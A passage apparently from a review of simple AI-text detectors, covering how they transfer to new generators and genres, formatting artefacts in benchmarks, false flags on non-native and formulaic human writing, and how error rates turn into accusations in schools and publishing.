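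If the classifiers received those values, every COLING text was far outside the range the PAN classifiers were trained on, for the feature they relied on most. Transfer would then have failed regardless of what the texts were like, and the SHAP comparison would partly be between two different features with the same name. However, the PAN combination did well on Ghostbuster, where the values are just as large, so the mismatch may affect only the table of averages.

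The errors of the COLING forest are easier to interpret. The mean gzip ratio was 0.535 for machine texts it caught, 0.628 for human texts it recognised and 0.724 for machine texts it missed. Many of the missed texts were very short. Their most common length was 14 words, compared with 34 words for the human texts it wrongly flagged. Short files compress badly, so the gzip ratio probably partly measured length. Pudasaini and colleagues recommend a minimum length for texts submitted to such a detector.

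### Leaving out a generator family or a kind of writing

El Attar and colleagues ran the most systematic transfer tests on simple classifiers, using a linear support vector machine with 284 features. They left out one of seven generator families at a time, then one of ten kinds of text, then one of each together.

| New in the test | Macro F1, familiar | Macro F1, new | AUROC, familiar | AUROC, new |
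|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator family | 0.741 | 0.624 | 0.985 | 0.957 |
| Kind of text | 0.903 | 0.800 | 0.986 | 0.964 |
| Both | 0.845 | 0.602 | 0.988 | 0.951 |

Mean macro F1 over the separate tests fell by 10 to 24 points, while mean AUROC fell by only 2 to 4. The classifiers still ranked most machine texts above most human texts in each test, but the cut-off for labelling a text as machine-generated was wrong.

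A rough estimate is that the classifier caught about 97 percent of machine texts but also flagged about 35 percent of human ones in the tests where both the family and the kind of text were new. This estimate fits the mean accuracy of 0.689, the average of 0.808 for the shares of human and machine texts labelled correctly, and the size of the test set, which implies six or seven human texts for every machine text. On a test with equal numbers of both, the same error rates would give a macro F1 of about 0.80 instead of 0.60.

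The first two rows of the table also don't show that new generators are harder than new subjects, because the two kinds of test have different mixes of human and machine texts. Tests on a single generator family have the same surplus of human texts, which lowers macro F1, while tests on a single kind of text are nearly balanced.

Scores varied widely around these means. EleutherAI's models had the largest drop of any model family, from 0.881 to 0.527, while the score for OpenAI's models rose from 0.555 to 0.610. Five-sentence stories, completions of everyday scenes and short news summaries lost the most among kinds of text, more than 20 points each, while scientific writing gained one point. El Attar and colleagues found that these three kinds differ from the others mainly in being shorter. When both the model family and the kind of text were new, scores ranged from 0.335 for EleutherAI's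 models writing encyclopedia-style paragraphs to 0.872 for Meta's OPT models writing scientific text.

Removing the lexical richness features, which mattered most in the matched ablation, also lowered the score for every new family and every new kind of text, by up to 28 points. As before, part of this effect may come from a consistent difference in length between the human and machine texts of this one benchmark.

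### Why one test on new texts still gives 0.811

El Attar and colleagues also report a test on new texts and new models in which the same method reached a macro F1 of 0.811. The average share of texts labelled correctly in each class was almost the same as in the test with a macro F1 of 0.602 (0.812 against 0.808). Macro F1 was higher in this test because it has about equal numbers of human and machine texts, so false alarms lower the score less.

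Its generators, GPT-4 and the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol, were also less unfamiliar to the classifier than they seem, because the training texts included output from three earlier OpenAI models. The stricter test excludes the whole OpenAI family from training. The 0.811 pools four kinds of text on which the classifier's performance varied widely.

| New kind of text | Macro F1, GPT-4 | Macro F1, GPT-5.6 Sol |
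|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| Film reviews | 0.905 | 0.815 |
| Medical abstracts | 0.885 | 0.806 |
| Conversations | 0.488 | 0.443 |

The classifier was almost perfect on news and no better than guessing on conversations. Text length may also partly explain the near-perfect news scores. The newer generator was harder to detect in reviews and medical abstracts.

The simple classifier compared well with a neural one on these new texts. Longformer had scored well above it on familiar texts, but its macro F1 fell from 0.907 there to 0.703 here. The AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.892 for Longformer and 0.883 for the support vector machine, so Longformer's drop in F1 was again mostly due to the cut-off.

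### From ChatGPT to Mistral and back

In March 2026 Baidya and colleagues compared several kinds of detector on two collections, HC3 and ELI5. HC3 is the collection of human and ChatGPT answers mentioned earlier. ELI5 pairs answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations with answers the researchers generated using Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023. They trained each detector on one length-matched collection and tested it on both. The table gives AUROCs.

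| Detector | HC3 to HC3 | ELI5 to ELI5 | HC3 to ELI5 | ELI5 to HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 22 features | 0.977 | 0.962 | 0.783 | 0.634 |
| Random forest, over 60 features | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.856 | 0.885 |
| Boosted trees, over 60 features | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.863 | 0.904 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.966 |

The forest on 22 features was excellent on the kind of text it was trained on and poor on other text. When trained on Mistral's answers, it gave ChatGPT's answers an average machine score of only 0.29, so most of them passed as human. The classifiers in El Attar and colleagues' tests made the opposite error, flagging too much human text as machine-generated.

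Baidya and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the change of subject and register, describing HC3 as formal and varied and ELI5 as conversational. But about 69 percent of the questions in their version of HC3 come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5, so most of the human writing was of the same kind in both collections. The change of generator probably caused more of the drop than they suggest.

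The larger feature set, which adds GPT-2 perplexity, transferred much better. It also adds several other kinds of feature, so the improvement can't be attributed to perplexity alone. But Baidya and colleagues also tested GPT-2 perplexity by itself, with no training, by ranking texts from most to least predictable. This scored 0.910 on HC3 and 0.907 on ELI5. On both collections, that was slightly better than the crossed boosted trees, which were trained on thousands of labelled texts with over 60 features and then tested on a different generator.

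This is good evidence that predictability transfers as a feature. However, both generators are old, and Mistral ran at temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.9, low-randomness settings that make its text easier to detect by perplexity.

AUROC again overstates how well the classifiers work in practice. The crossed boosted trees were right only 73 percent of the time in each direction, because the average machine text scored about 0.5, which was the cut-off.

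Another of their experiments changed only the generator. They had five open models answer the same questions and trained standard classifiers on embeddings of one model's answers at a time. A support vector machine trained on Llama-2-13B had an AUROC of 0.992 on that model and 0.818 on Llama-3.1-8B. A random forest trained on TinyLlama had 1.000 on TinyLlama and 0.812 on Llama-3.1-8B. The fine-tuned RoBERTa trained on ChatGPT's HC3 answers did much better, scoring 0.976 to 0.993 on all five models' answers to HC3 questions. Simple classifiers seem to lose more AUROC than good neural ones when only the generator changes, even when both start from a neural representation of the text.

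### Do shifts in style predict the failures?

If a detector relies on certain features, it should fail when those features change. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, tested this idea on fine-tuned networks, not simple classifiers. They collected human-written abstracts, news, product reviews and long answers to questions, had seven open models write counterparts under six styles of prompt, and trained a separate detector for each combination.

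The detectors were nearly perfect on familiar combinations. Those trained on abstracts were right only 57 percent of the time on news, where detectors trained on reviews or answers did better. Xia and colleagues had removed repeated spaces, web addresses, headings, bullet points and stock openings such as "Certainly!" beforehand, so leftover formatting is unlikely to explain much of the drop. Prompt style mattered less, except that accuracy fell to between 80 and 89 percent when prompts included three human examples.

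They then measured 80 linguistic features. For each one, they took the gap between human and machine texts in the training data, subtracted the gap in the test data, and correlated this shift with accuracy. For example, if human texts use the passive voice 3 percentage points more than machine texts in the training data and 1 point more in the test data, the shift is 2 points.

When the generator changed, some of these shifts correlated with accuracy. The strongest overall correlations were 0.42 for past tenses with one network and 0.39 for the pronoun "it" with the other. The worst failures occurred when the kind of text changed. There, the strongest correlations were about 0.3, for the passive voice, and none of the 80 features remained significant after correction for the number of features tested.

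Xia and colleagues also report correlations above 0.7 for particular combinations of generator and kind of text. Each is the highest among 80 features, calculated over 36 results, and the highest of 80 would reach roughly 0.4 to 0.5 by chance alone. The largest correlations are still too high to dismiss as chance, but chance could explain many of the others in the same table. The method may also miss real effects, because a linear correlation would be close to zero if a detector failed both when the gap between human and machine texts grew and when it shrank.

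Baidya and colleagues tried a related idea, measuring how far each new generator's texts were from ChatGPT's in a neural network's internal representation. Contrary to their expectations, the two closest generators, both small Qwen models, tended to cause the largest losses. Neither approach yet lets a user predict whether a detector will work on an unfamiliar batch of texts.

### Line breaks as evidence of authorship

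Some benchmark scores don't carry over because the benchmark never tested authorship. Voznyuk and Grabovoy audited ten sets of scientific texts from six published resources in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (October 2026). They trained a logistic regression on 27 surface features that ignore which words a text uses, such as length, type-token ratio, and the rates of commas, digits and line breaks. They also tried four formatting features alone: the rates of line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes.

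In the table, "cleaned" means that the text of both classes was converted to the same plain formatting. The last column gives results for a logistic regression on weighted counts of words and word pairs, for comparison. SemEval 2024 reuses human texts from M4, and COLING 2025 reuses human texts from SemEval 2024.

| Texts | 27 features, macro F1 | 27 features, cleaned | Formatting alone, AUROC | Word counts, macro F1 |
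|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval 2024, arXiv abstracts | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.880 |
| M4, arXiv abstracts | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 | 0.917 |
| COLING 2025, arXiv abstracts | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 | 0.916 |
| M4, peer reviews | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.822 | 0.998 |
| GPABench2, computer science abstracts | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 | 0.999 |
| CHEAT, computer science abstracts | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 | 0.992 |

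The cause in the arXiv sets is formatting. The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source files, with lines typically 76 characters long, while the machine abstracts came from the models' interfaces as unbroken blocks. In M4 and SemEval, every human abstract contained a double space but only about 2 percent of the machine abstracts did, so checking for a double space separates the two almost perfectly. COLING's organisers removed the double-space difference, but line breaks remained in 91 percent of human abstracts and 26 percent of machine ones.

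This is an artefact of how the texts were collected, and it would vanish if someone pasted both kinds into a plain text box. In the two computer science sets, formatting predicts the class no better than chance, yet the 27 features still separate the classes well, mainly because average word length differs. Cleaning can't remove that difference, because it is in the writing itself.

Even a real difference in style may be specific to one generator or to the researchers' prompts, and only a transfer test can show whether it holds elsewhere.

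### Which detectors fall for it

A benchmark with an artefact doesn't prove that a given detector uses it. To check, Voznyuk and Grabovoy edited the formatting of machine-written documents without changing a word:

1. They stripped the line breaks, extra spaces and typographic marks from each machine text.
2. They re-wrapped it to look like the human texts of that collection, using line lengths and double spaces at the measured rates.
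3. As a control, they re-wrapped another copy to look like the collection's machine texts.
4. They counted how many correct "machine" verdicts changed to "human" after step 2, and subtracted those that changed after step 3.

They tried this on three public neural detectors that had not trained on these benchmarks. A RoBERTa detector released with HC3 reversed 42 to 58 percent of its correct verdicts on the arXiv abstracts, where it had caught fewer than half of the machine texts. OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector reversed 23 to 35 percent. The average scores of RADAR, which was trained against a paraphrasing program, hardly changed. In one collection where the machine texts had line breaks and the human ones didn't, the effect on the RoBERTa detector was in the opposite direction, as expected if formatting is the cause.

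Voznyuk and Grabovoy also trained their own networks. RoBERTa, which can register line breaks, scored at least 0.995 on the three arXiv sets. It scored 0.333 on each of four collections without a formatting difference, which on a balanced test means that it gave every text the same label. Training on cleaned texts instead raised its average on these four collections to 0.652. The tokenizer of another network, DeBERTa, discards line breaks, so DeBERTa could not use the artefact and scored only 0.69 to 0.77 on the arXiv sets.

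The audit didn't include the simple detectors described so far, but its findings probably explain some of their results. Pudasaini and colleagues counted a new paragraph at every line break, and the paragraph count was the COLING forest's most influential feature. The human texts that the forest recognised had a median of 17 "paragraphs" and a median length of 212 words. At COLING's average of about six characters a word, 212 words fill 16 or 17 lines of 76 characters, so many of those "paragraphs" were probably wrapped lines of arXiv abstracts.

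Line breaks can also affect predictability features. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps them, as RoBERTa's does, so a break in the middle of a sentence can add surprisal unrelated to the author's choice of words. The effect may be small, since Binoculars reached a macro F1 of only 0.70 to 0.74 on the arXiv sets despite having access to the same cue. Detector builders can avoid the problem by normalizing the whitespace in all texts before computing features.

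Cleaning barely lowered scores on seven of the ten sets. On the cleaned arXiv sets, the 27 surface features still reached 0.73 to 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5, and word counts, which ignore spacing, reached 0.88 to 0.92. The problem may be smaller outside scientific writing. Voznyuk and Grabovoy note that the RAID paper reported similar cues in its benchmark, such as numbered lists in generated recipes, and estimated that they made little difference.

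The audit also gives no easy way to predict transfer. Across the ten sets, how well surface features separated the classes was not significantly related to how much performance a detector trained on that set lost on other data (rank correlation −0.16). With only ten sets, the audit could have missed a moderate relation. But a weak relation would make sense, because surface features can separate the classes through either an artefact or a real difference in style, and only the artefact is certain to disappear in other data.

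### A stable style in generated text

In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (August 2026) present evidence for a style that does persist. They had eight open models write Wikipedia articles, how-to guides, research abstracts, Reddit answers and stories, then trained logistic regressions on 14 features. None of the features counts line breaks, which matters because the human abstracts came from M4.

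Their classifier was 91.7 percent accurate on all the texts together. Separate classifiers for each kind of writing were 93 to 96 percent accurate. Those for each generator were 92 to 99 percent accurate for seven of the eight generators and 79 percent accurate for GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's larger open model.

The researchers then shuffled each feature in the training texts, retrained, and measured the loss of accuracy in all 14 conditions. Lexical diversity ranked among the five most important features in 13 of them and entropy in 12. Entropy here measures how evenly a text spreads its words over its own vocabulary, without using a language model. Machine texts averaged about two human standard deviations above human texts in diversity and one above in entropy. Which other features ranked in the top five depended on the generator and the kind of writing.

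Text length alone can't produce this pattern. Longer texts tend to have higher word entropy but lower diversity, whereas the machine texts were higher on both. Shan and colleagues also report that the two features stayed among the most important when they controlled for length and when they held out individual generators or kinds of writing.

The direction agrees with the high diversity of recent chatbots' texts, so a detector that learned the older pattern of low diversity would treat their high diversity as a sign of human writing. Most of the accuracies are also matched scores. They show that the same features remain useful when a classifier is retrained on each generator, but not that one trained classifier works on all of them.

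Text from two commercial models was harder to detect, with accuracies of 82.1 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 78.6 percent for GPT-5.4 mini. Diversity was the most important feature for Gemini but only the fourth most important for GPT-5.4 mini. The lower accuracy may not be due to the models. A similar side experiment with Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0.7 gave 80.7 percent, while the main experiment gave 97.8 percent with the same model and temperature. The side experiments evidently differed from the main one in some other way, perhaps in using fewer texts.

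### Text that a model has edited

Many people use a language model to polish a draft rather than to write one. Shan and colleagues had three models edit 1,000 of their human texts, using 31 instructions that ranged from correcting the grammar to paraphrasing or adding detail, each at three intended strengths. This gave about 279,000 edited texts, nearly all of which they analysed.

Editing didn't push the texts towards the style of generated ones. It raised lexical diversity slightly and lowered entropy slightly, whereas generation had clearly raised both. Its largest effect was to lower lexical density, the share of content words. The three editors also differed, and GPT-OSS 120B raised entropy although entropy fell overall.

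| Distinction | 14 features, AUROC | EditLens, AUROC | Both combined, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or generated | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Edited or generated | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Human or edited | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

EditLens is a fine-tuned network that estimates how much of a text a model has changed, and the table shows its larger version. The simple classifier distinguished edited text from generated text almost perfectly but was much worse at distinguishing edited text from untouched human writing. Shan and colleagues also trained a classifier to choose among all three classes, and it mistook edited texts for human ones far more often than for generated ones. A detector trained only on fully generated text will therefore probably miss most edited drafts.

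The 0.80 is modest even though the change in lexical density was very large by the measure used. That measure divides the average change by how much the change varies from text to text, so it is large whenever editing changes every text by nearly the same amount. Suppose editing lowers the share of content words by about 3 percentage points in every text, while human writers differ by 5 points or more. Someone with the original draft would see the change, but someone with only the edited version couldn't tell it from the work of a writer who uses fewer content words anyway.

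## Errors on human writing: who is wrongly flagged, and how often

Every feature in a simple detector measures a property that human writing can also have, such as low perplexity.

Plain wording and standard grammar make human writing easier to predict. For example, "important" is easier to predict than "seminal" as a description of a result. Formulaic genres are also predictable. The sentence "All participants gave written informed consent" has low surprisal whoever wrote it, because thousands of medical papers contain nearly the same words. The case study *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (2026) assumes that academic prose in a second language is also formulaic, with recurring features that make it predictable.

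Detectors can also wrongly flag human writing that was in the scoring model's training data. The Gettysburg Address appears there many times, so after "Four score and seven" the model gives nearly every word a probability close to 1. Less famous writing may be affected too. In NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch explains that text from a language model's training data is unusually predictable to that model. He suggests this could explain a result from late 2022, when the science blogger Janelle Shane tested excerpts from her own 2019 book and one detector rated a passage as machine-written with 98.7 percent confidence. The explanation is plausible, though nobody seems to have checked whether the scoring model had memorized the book. It doesn't apply to a new, unpublished essay.

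Vocabulary features put different writers at risk of being wrongly flagged, depending on the training data. A random forest trained on the often repetitive text of early chatbots may be more likely to flag people who use a small vocabulary, while one trained on recent machine text may be more likely to flag people who use a large one.

### The dispute over non-native writers

For *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran two sets of essays through seven public detectors in March 2023: Originality.AI, Quil.org, Sapling, OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, Crossplag, GPTZero and ZeroGPT. The first set was 91 essays from a Chinese education forum, written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, in 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. The second was 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13 years old.

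On average, the detectors flagged 61.2 percent of the TOEFL essays and 5.2 percent of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had clearly lower perplexity under GPT-2 XL than the others.

Liang and colleagues then asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. Perplexity rose, and the average false positive rate fell to 11.8 percent, even though the essays now contained machine-written wording. This is good evidence that the detectors depended heavily on how predictable the vocabulary was. In the reverse experiment, ChatGPT simplified the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, and the rate rose from 5.2 to 56.7 percent. This result is weaker evidence, because ChatGPT had rewritten the essays and a flag was no longer clearly a mistake.

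They also measured the perplexity of abstracts from 1,574 papers accepted at ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline came before ChatGPT's release. Authors based in countries where English isn't the native language wrote more predictable abstracts (one-sided p = 0.035). A two-sided test would give about 0.07, so this difference is much less certain than the one between the essays.

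The study's main weakness is its comparison group. The TOEFL writers and the eighth-graders differ in age, task and schooling as well as native language. Thirteen-year-olds also make spelling mistakes and use odd phrasing, which raise perplexity, so they were probably unusually easy to recognise as human. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) judged the evidence at the time too thin to establish a bias. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, had reported no such bias in its own tests on longer texts, and Liang and colleagues hadn't tested Turnitin's detector. The paper added that a bias would be unsurprising in any detector that uses perplexity.

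The best counter-evidence comes from ETS, which runs TOEFL and the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate school. Yang Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained their own detectors on linguistic measures and perplexity to separate ChatGPT's essays from those of GRE candidates. The detectors were close to 100 percent accurate, and the researchers found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers.

Both results can be right, because the designs differ in two ways:

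- Liang and colleagues used finished products whose builders had no particular reason to include learners' essays in the training data. Jiang and colleagues trained on essays from the exam they were testing, so the classifier could learn that simple, correct English is often human.
- In the GRE study, native and non-native writers had taken the same exam. Liang and colleagues compared two sets of essays from different settings, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with native language.

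A teacher who pastes an essay into a public detection website is in the situation Liang and colleagues tested. Few schools have anything like ETS's large archive of exam essays from before ChatGPT. Jiang's result also comes from training and testing on the same kinds of essay and generator, so it gives little assurance about newer generators or other kinds of essay.

Later evidence mostly supports the claim that general-purpose detectors are biased against non-native writers. Kirichenko cites a 2026 study of sixteen systems by Stowe and colleagues, in which essays by learners of English were labelled machine-written more often. But "non-native" is a rough category. In the study comparing ChatGPT with 240 people, the 120 non-native writers had about the same lexical diversity as the native writers. They may have been more fluent than the TOEFL candidates.

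### The same manuscript before and after editing

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared manuscripts by non-native speakers with the same manuscripts after a native-speaking editor had corrected them, which avoided comparing different writers. The manuscripts came from clients of Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the three researchers. The study tested 13 public detectors on 135,389 pairs, of which 104,752 date from 2018 to 2022 and are almost certainly free of ChatGPT's influence. The table gives false positive rates on those older pairs for seven of the detectors.

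| Detector | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DivEye | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| MAGE network | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Plain log-likelihood | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Most of the differences between rows reflect the choice of cut-off. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, without adjusting the cut-off for each detector. A rate of 99.8 percent shows that 0.5 was the wrong cut-off for that detector. Binoculars' rate of zero is hard to interpret because the study included no machine text, and a detector that never flags anything would also have a rate of zero.

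The changes after editing are more informative. The same corrections made Fast-DetectGPT flag more manuscripts and the MAGE network, a fine-tuned one, flag fewer. (The paper's figures for these changes aren't consistent. Elsewhere it gives DivEye a fall of 1.2 points over the same period, which is impossible from a starting rate of 0.4 percent. The two sets of figures do agree on the direction for Fast-DetectGPT and MAGE.)

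Different kinds of editing can explain the apparent conflict with Liang and colleagues' result, in which more native-sounding wording raised perplexity and lowered the number of flags. ChatGPT replaced plain words with fancier ones, which are harder to predict. A human editor mainly corrects grammar and awkward phrases, which tends to make a text more predictable because grammatical errors are hard for a language model to predict. The non-native writers most at risk of being flagged on perplexity are therefore probably those who write simply and correctly, while beginners' mistakes may partly protect them.

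Park and colleagues had no manuscripts by native speakers, so their study can't settle whether non-native authors get more false flags than native ones.

### Genre and formal requirements

Kirichenko studied 803 Russian texts written by people and published before 2022, and 1,079 generated by four recent language models. One of the detectors was a logistic regression on 22 style features. Kirichenko trained it on 18 splits of the data, each of which held out a group of texts, such as one source or genre, for testing. The table shows how often it flagged human texts.

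| Human texts | Number | Median false positive rate | Range over splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 167 | 6.6% | 4.2–52.1% |
| Literary prose | 180 | 6.4% | 0–12.8% |
| Translations | 73 | 3.4% | 1.4–12.3% |
| Web copy written for search engines | 231 | 2.6% | 0–37.7% |
| News | 152 | 1.3% | 0–6.6% |
| All | 803 | 3.8% | 2.6–31.0% |

Scientific papers were wrongly flagged at about five times the median rate of news. Literary prose had nearly the same rate as scientific papers, although Kirichenko rated it the least regimented of these genres and science the most, so formal rules don't readily explain the difference. The figure for prose rests on only two splits and the one for web copy on four, so neither is reliable. All the formal texts were also scientific papers and all the translations came from a single source, so the data can't separate formality from genre, or genre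 from source. One of the three news sources had a median rate of 3.3 percent and the other two had zero.

The ranges matter more to users than the medians because users cannot know in advance whether the classifier will do well or badly on a new batch. In the worst split, it flagged more than half of the scientific papers.

To study formal requirements separately, Kirichenko had each language model write on the same 45 tasks under a neutral brief, a strict editorial brief and a brief to avoid the usual marks of machine text. The strict brief raised the machine score on a hand-built style index by 3.3 points out of 100 over the neutral brief, and the classifier's machine probability by about 0.05. Mean surprisal hardly changed. With layout features removed from the index, the strict brief instead lowered the score by 1.7 points.

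So a detector based on style can reach a different verdict on the same author when the instructions are stricter. This is probably true of people too, such as students who must follow a fixed essay structure, but the experiment covered only machine authors. Kirichenko didn't vary human writers' instructions or preparation, and found no study among the 73 reviewed that changed the writing conditions while keeping the author's origin (human or machine) fixed.

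### From error rates to accusations

The random forest that Pudasaini and colleagues trained on PAN caught 97.6 percent of machine texts and wrongly flagged 11.04 percent of human ones in its matched test. Suppose a school runs it on 1,000 essays, of which language models wrote 100:

correct flags = 100 × 0.976 ≈ 98

false flags = 900 × 0.1104 ≈ 99

The forest flags 197 essays, and half of those flags are false. With a false positive rate of 0.5 percent and the same catch rate, four or five flags would be false, or about 4 percent of the total.

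The school doesn't know how many of the essays are machine-written, so the table covers four possibilities.

| Machine essays among 1,000 | False share of flags at 11.04% | False share of flags at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 34% |
| 50 | 68% | 9% |
| 100 | 50% | 4% |
| 500 | 10% | 0.5% |

The fewer essays in a class are machine-written, the larger the share of the detector's flags that are false. Even with a false positive rate of 0.5 percent, about a third of the flags are false if only ten essays in a thousand are machine-written and the detector catches all ten.

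A stricter cut-off also catches fewer machine texts, so a real forest wouldn't still catch 97.6 percent of them at a false positive rate of 0.5 percent. This does little harm to the students, because most of the benefit of the lower false positive rate remains. If the forest caught only half of the 100 machine essays, it would flag those 50 and four or five human essays, so about 8 percent of the accusations would be false.

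An average false positive rate can conceal large differences between groups. If non-native speakers wrote 90 of the same 900 human essays, detectors with the error rates Liang and colleagues measured in 2023 would flag about 55 of those 90 and 42 of the other 810. The overall false positive rate would be 10.8 percent, almost exactly the forest's, but a tenth of the honest students would receive more than half of the false positives. Nobody has tested Pudasaini and colleagues' forest for such a bias, so this example doesn't show that it has one.

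Errors also repeat for the same writers, because people keep their writing habits. Some honest students would get flag after flag while others got none, and a teacher could easily mistake the repetition for confirmation. If errors were independent, a student who wrote 20 essays would have a 90 percent chance of at least one false flag at a rate of 11.04 percent per essay, and about a 10 percent chance at a rate of 0.5 percent.

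Agreement between detectors is weaker evidence than it looks, because detectors that rely on similar features make mistakes on the same texts. Seven detectors had an average false positive rate of 61.2 percent on 91 TOEFL essays. If their errors were independent, all seven would be expected to flag at most 3.2 percent of the essays, or about 3, but they all flagged 18.

### How low commercial detectors go

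Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested whether any detector could keep its false positive rate within 0.5 percent. They used 1,992 passages of news, blogs, consumer reviews, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés. The machine passages came from GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all since replaced. They compared three commercial detectors, Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, with an open RoBERTa model. None of the four is a random forest on computed features.

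Only Pangram, a neural detector, stayed within the limit while catching nearly all the machine text. On medium and long passages it almost never mistook human text for machine text or the reverse, and it performed fairly well on passages under 50 words. Jabarian and Imas considered RoBERTa unsuitable for high-stakes use.

The false-flag rate on new texts could be somewhat higher than 0.5 percent, because Jabarian and Imas set the cut-offs on the same sample they used to measure the errors. The figure is also imprecise, since 0.5 percent of the human passages in their corpus is fewer than ten. Pangram's chief executive estimates a much lower rate of about one in 10,000, according to 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a Witch Hunt*. Confirming that would take roughly 30,000 human texts without a single false flag.

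In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero, but not a random forest, on 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, though with a sample of that size the true error rate could still be as high as 1 percent. Of the 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9 percent and GPTZero 8.9 percent.

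These later flags aren't confirmed errors, since some authors had probably used a language model. Pangram flagged 2.1 percent of recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6 percent of those in theology, and GPTZero flagged 1.1 and 15.2 percent. Karr and colleagues treat this as uneven behaviour across disciplines and tell institutions to expect higher rates outside the sciences. Greater use of language models in theology, or more of the kind of use that leaves traces, would explain the pattern better, because the detectors flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015 in the same study. If theologians' normal prose looked machine-made, the detectors should have flagged some of them. However, the detectors may have had an advantage on the older abstracts if their makers had used public papers from that period as examples of human writing.

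Karr and colleagues also report that texts with more long words and more academic vocabulary got higher machine scores, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.35. That would mean formal writers, rather than plain ones, are at risk of being wrongly flagged. But they pooled the original abstracts with versions that Gemini had rewritten, so the correlations may only show that Gemini tends to use long words.

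In these results, people who use a model to polish their own text face the greater risk of being flagged. Pangram flagged 80 percent of the recent abstracts after Gemini had revised them. Pangram and GPTZero each caught fewer than 4 percent of the machine versions after these had been run through a commercial "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors.

### Schools and publishers

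Turnitin warns on its website that a score shouldn't be the only basis for action against a student, and it considers scores of 20 percent or lower less reliable (Michigan Public, 2025). It also puts avoiding false accusations ahead of catching all machine writing. The Broward school district, which has more than 230,000 students, uses Turnitin's tool knowing that it makes mistakes. Sherri Wilson, the district's director of innovative learning, describes the tool as a way to start conversations and give feedback, not for grading.

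A student can show drafts or explain an argument in a conversation, but editors have less time for that. Neil Clarke, who publishes the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, told NPR that submissions rose from about 1,100 a month in 2021 to twice that by February 2023, when he temporarily closed the submission portal. He doesn't screen manuscripts with a detector, though he thinks some tools could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. He says suspicious manuscripts "should end in rejection, not an accusation". This spares writers a public charge, but those who get an ordinary rejection never learn that a detector played a part and can't contest it.

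Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, learned by email from a prospective client that several detection tools had flagged her writing sample, which she says she wrote entirely herself. McGraw told the client that the work was her own but didn't press the matter. She was paid for the samples but believes she lost the larger job because of the flags. The client told NPR that she chose another writer for experience and fit. The flags from several tools probably looked like stronger evidence than they were, because detectors often make the same errors.

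The Authors Guild, which represents writers, said in May 2026 that detectors create "an environment reminiscent of witch hunts", in which writers fear accusations they can't answer. It also worries about machine text that detectors miss, because it makes readers lose trust in publishers.

McGraw now avoids certain words and constructions, has given up the em dash, and sometimes leaves out commas on purpose, hoping the inconsistency will look human. A missing comma raises surprisal a little, so leaving some out might help against a detector that relies on perplexity. It would help less against one that weighs patterns across a whole piece, which is how Callison-Burch describes current detectors.
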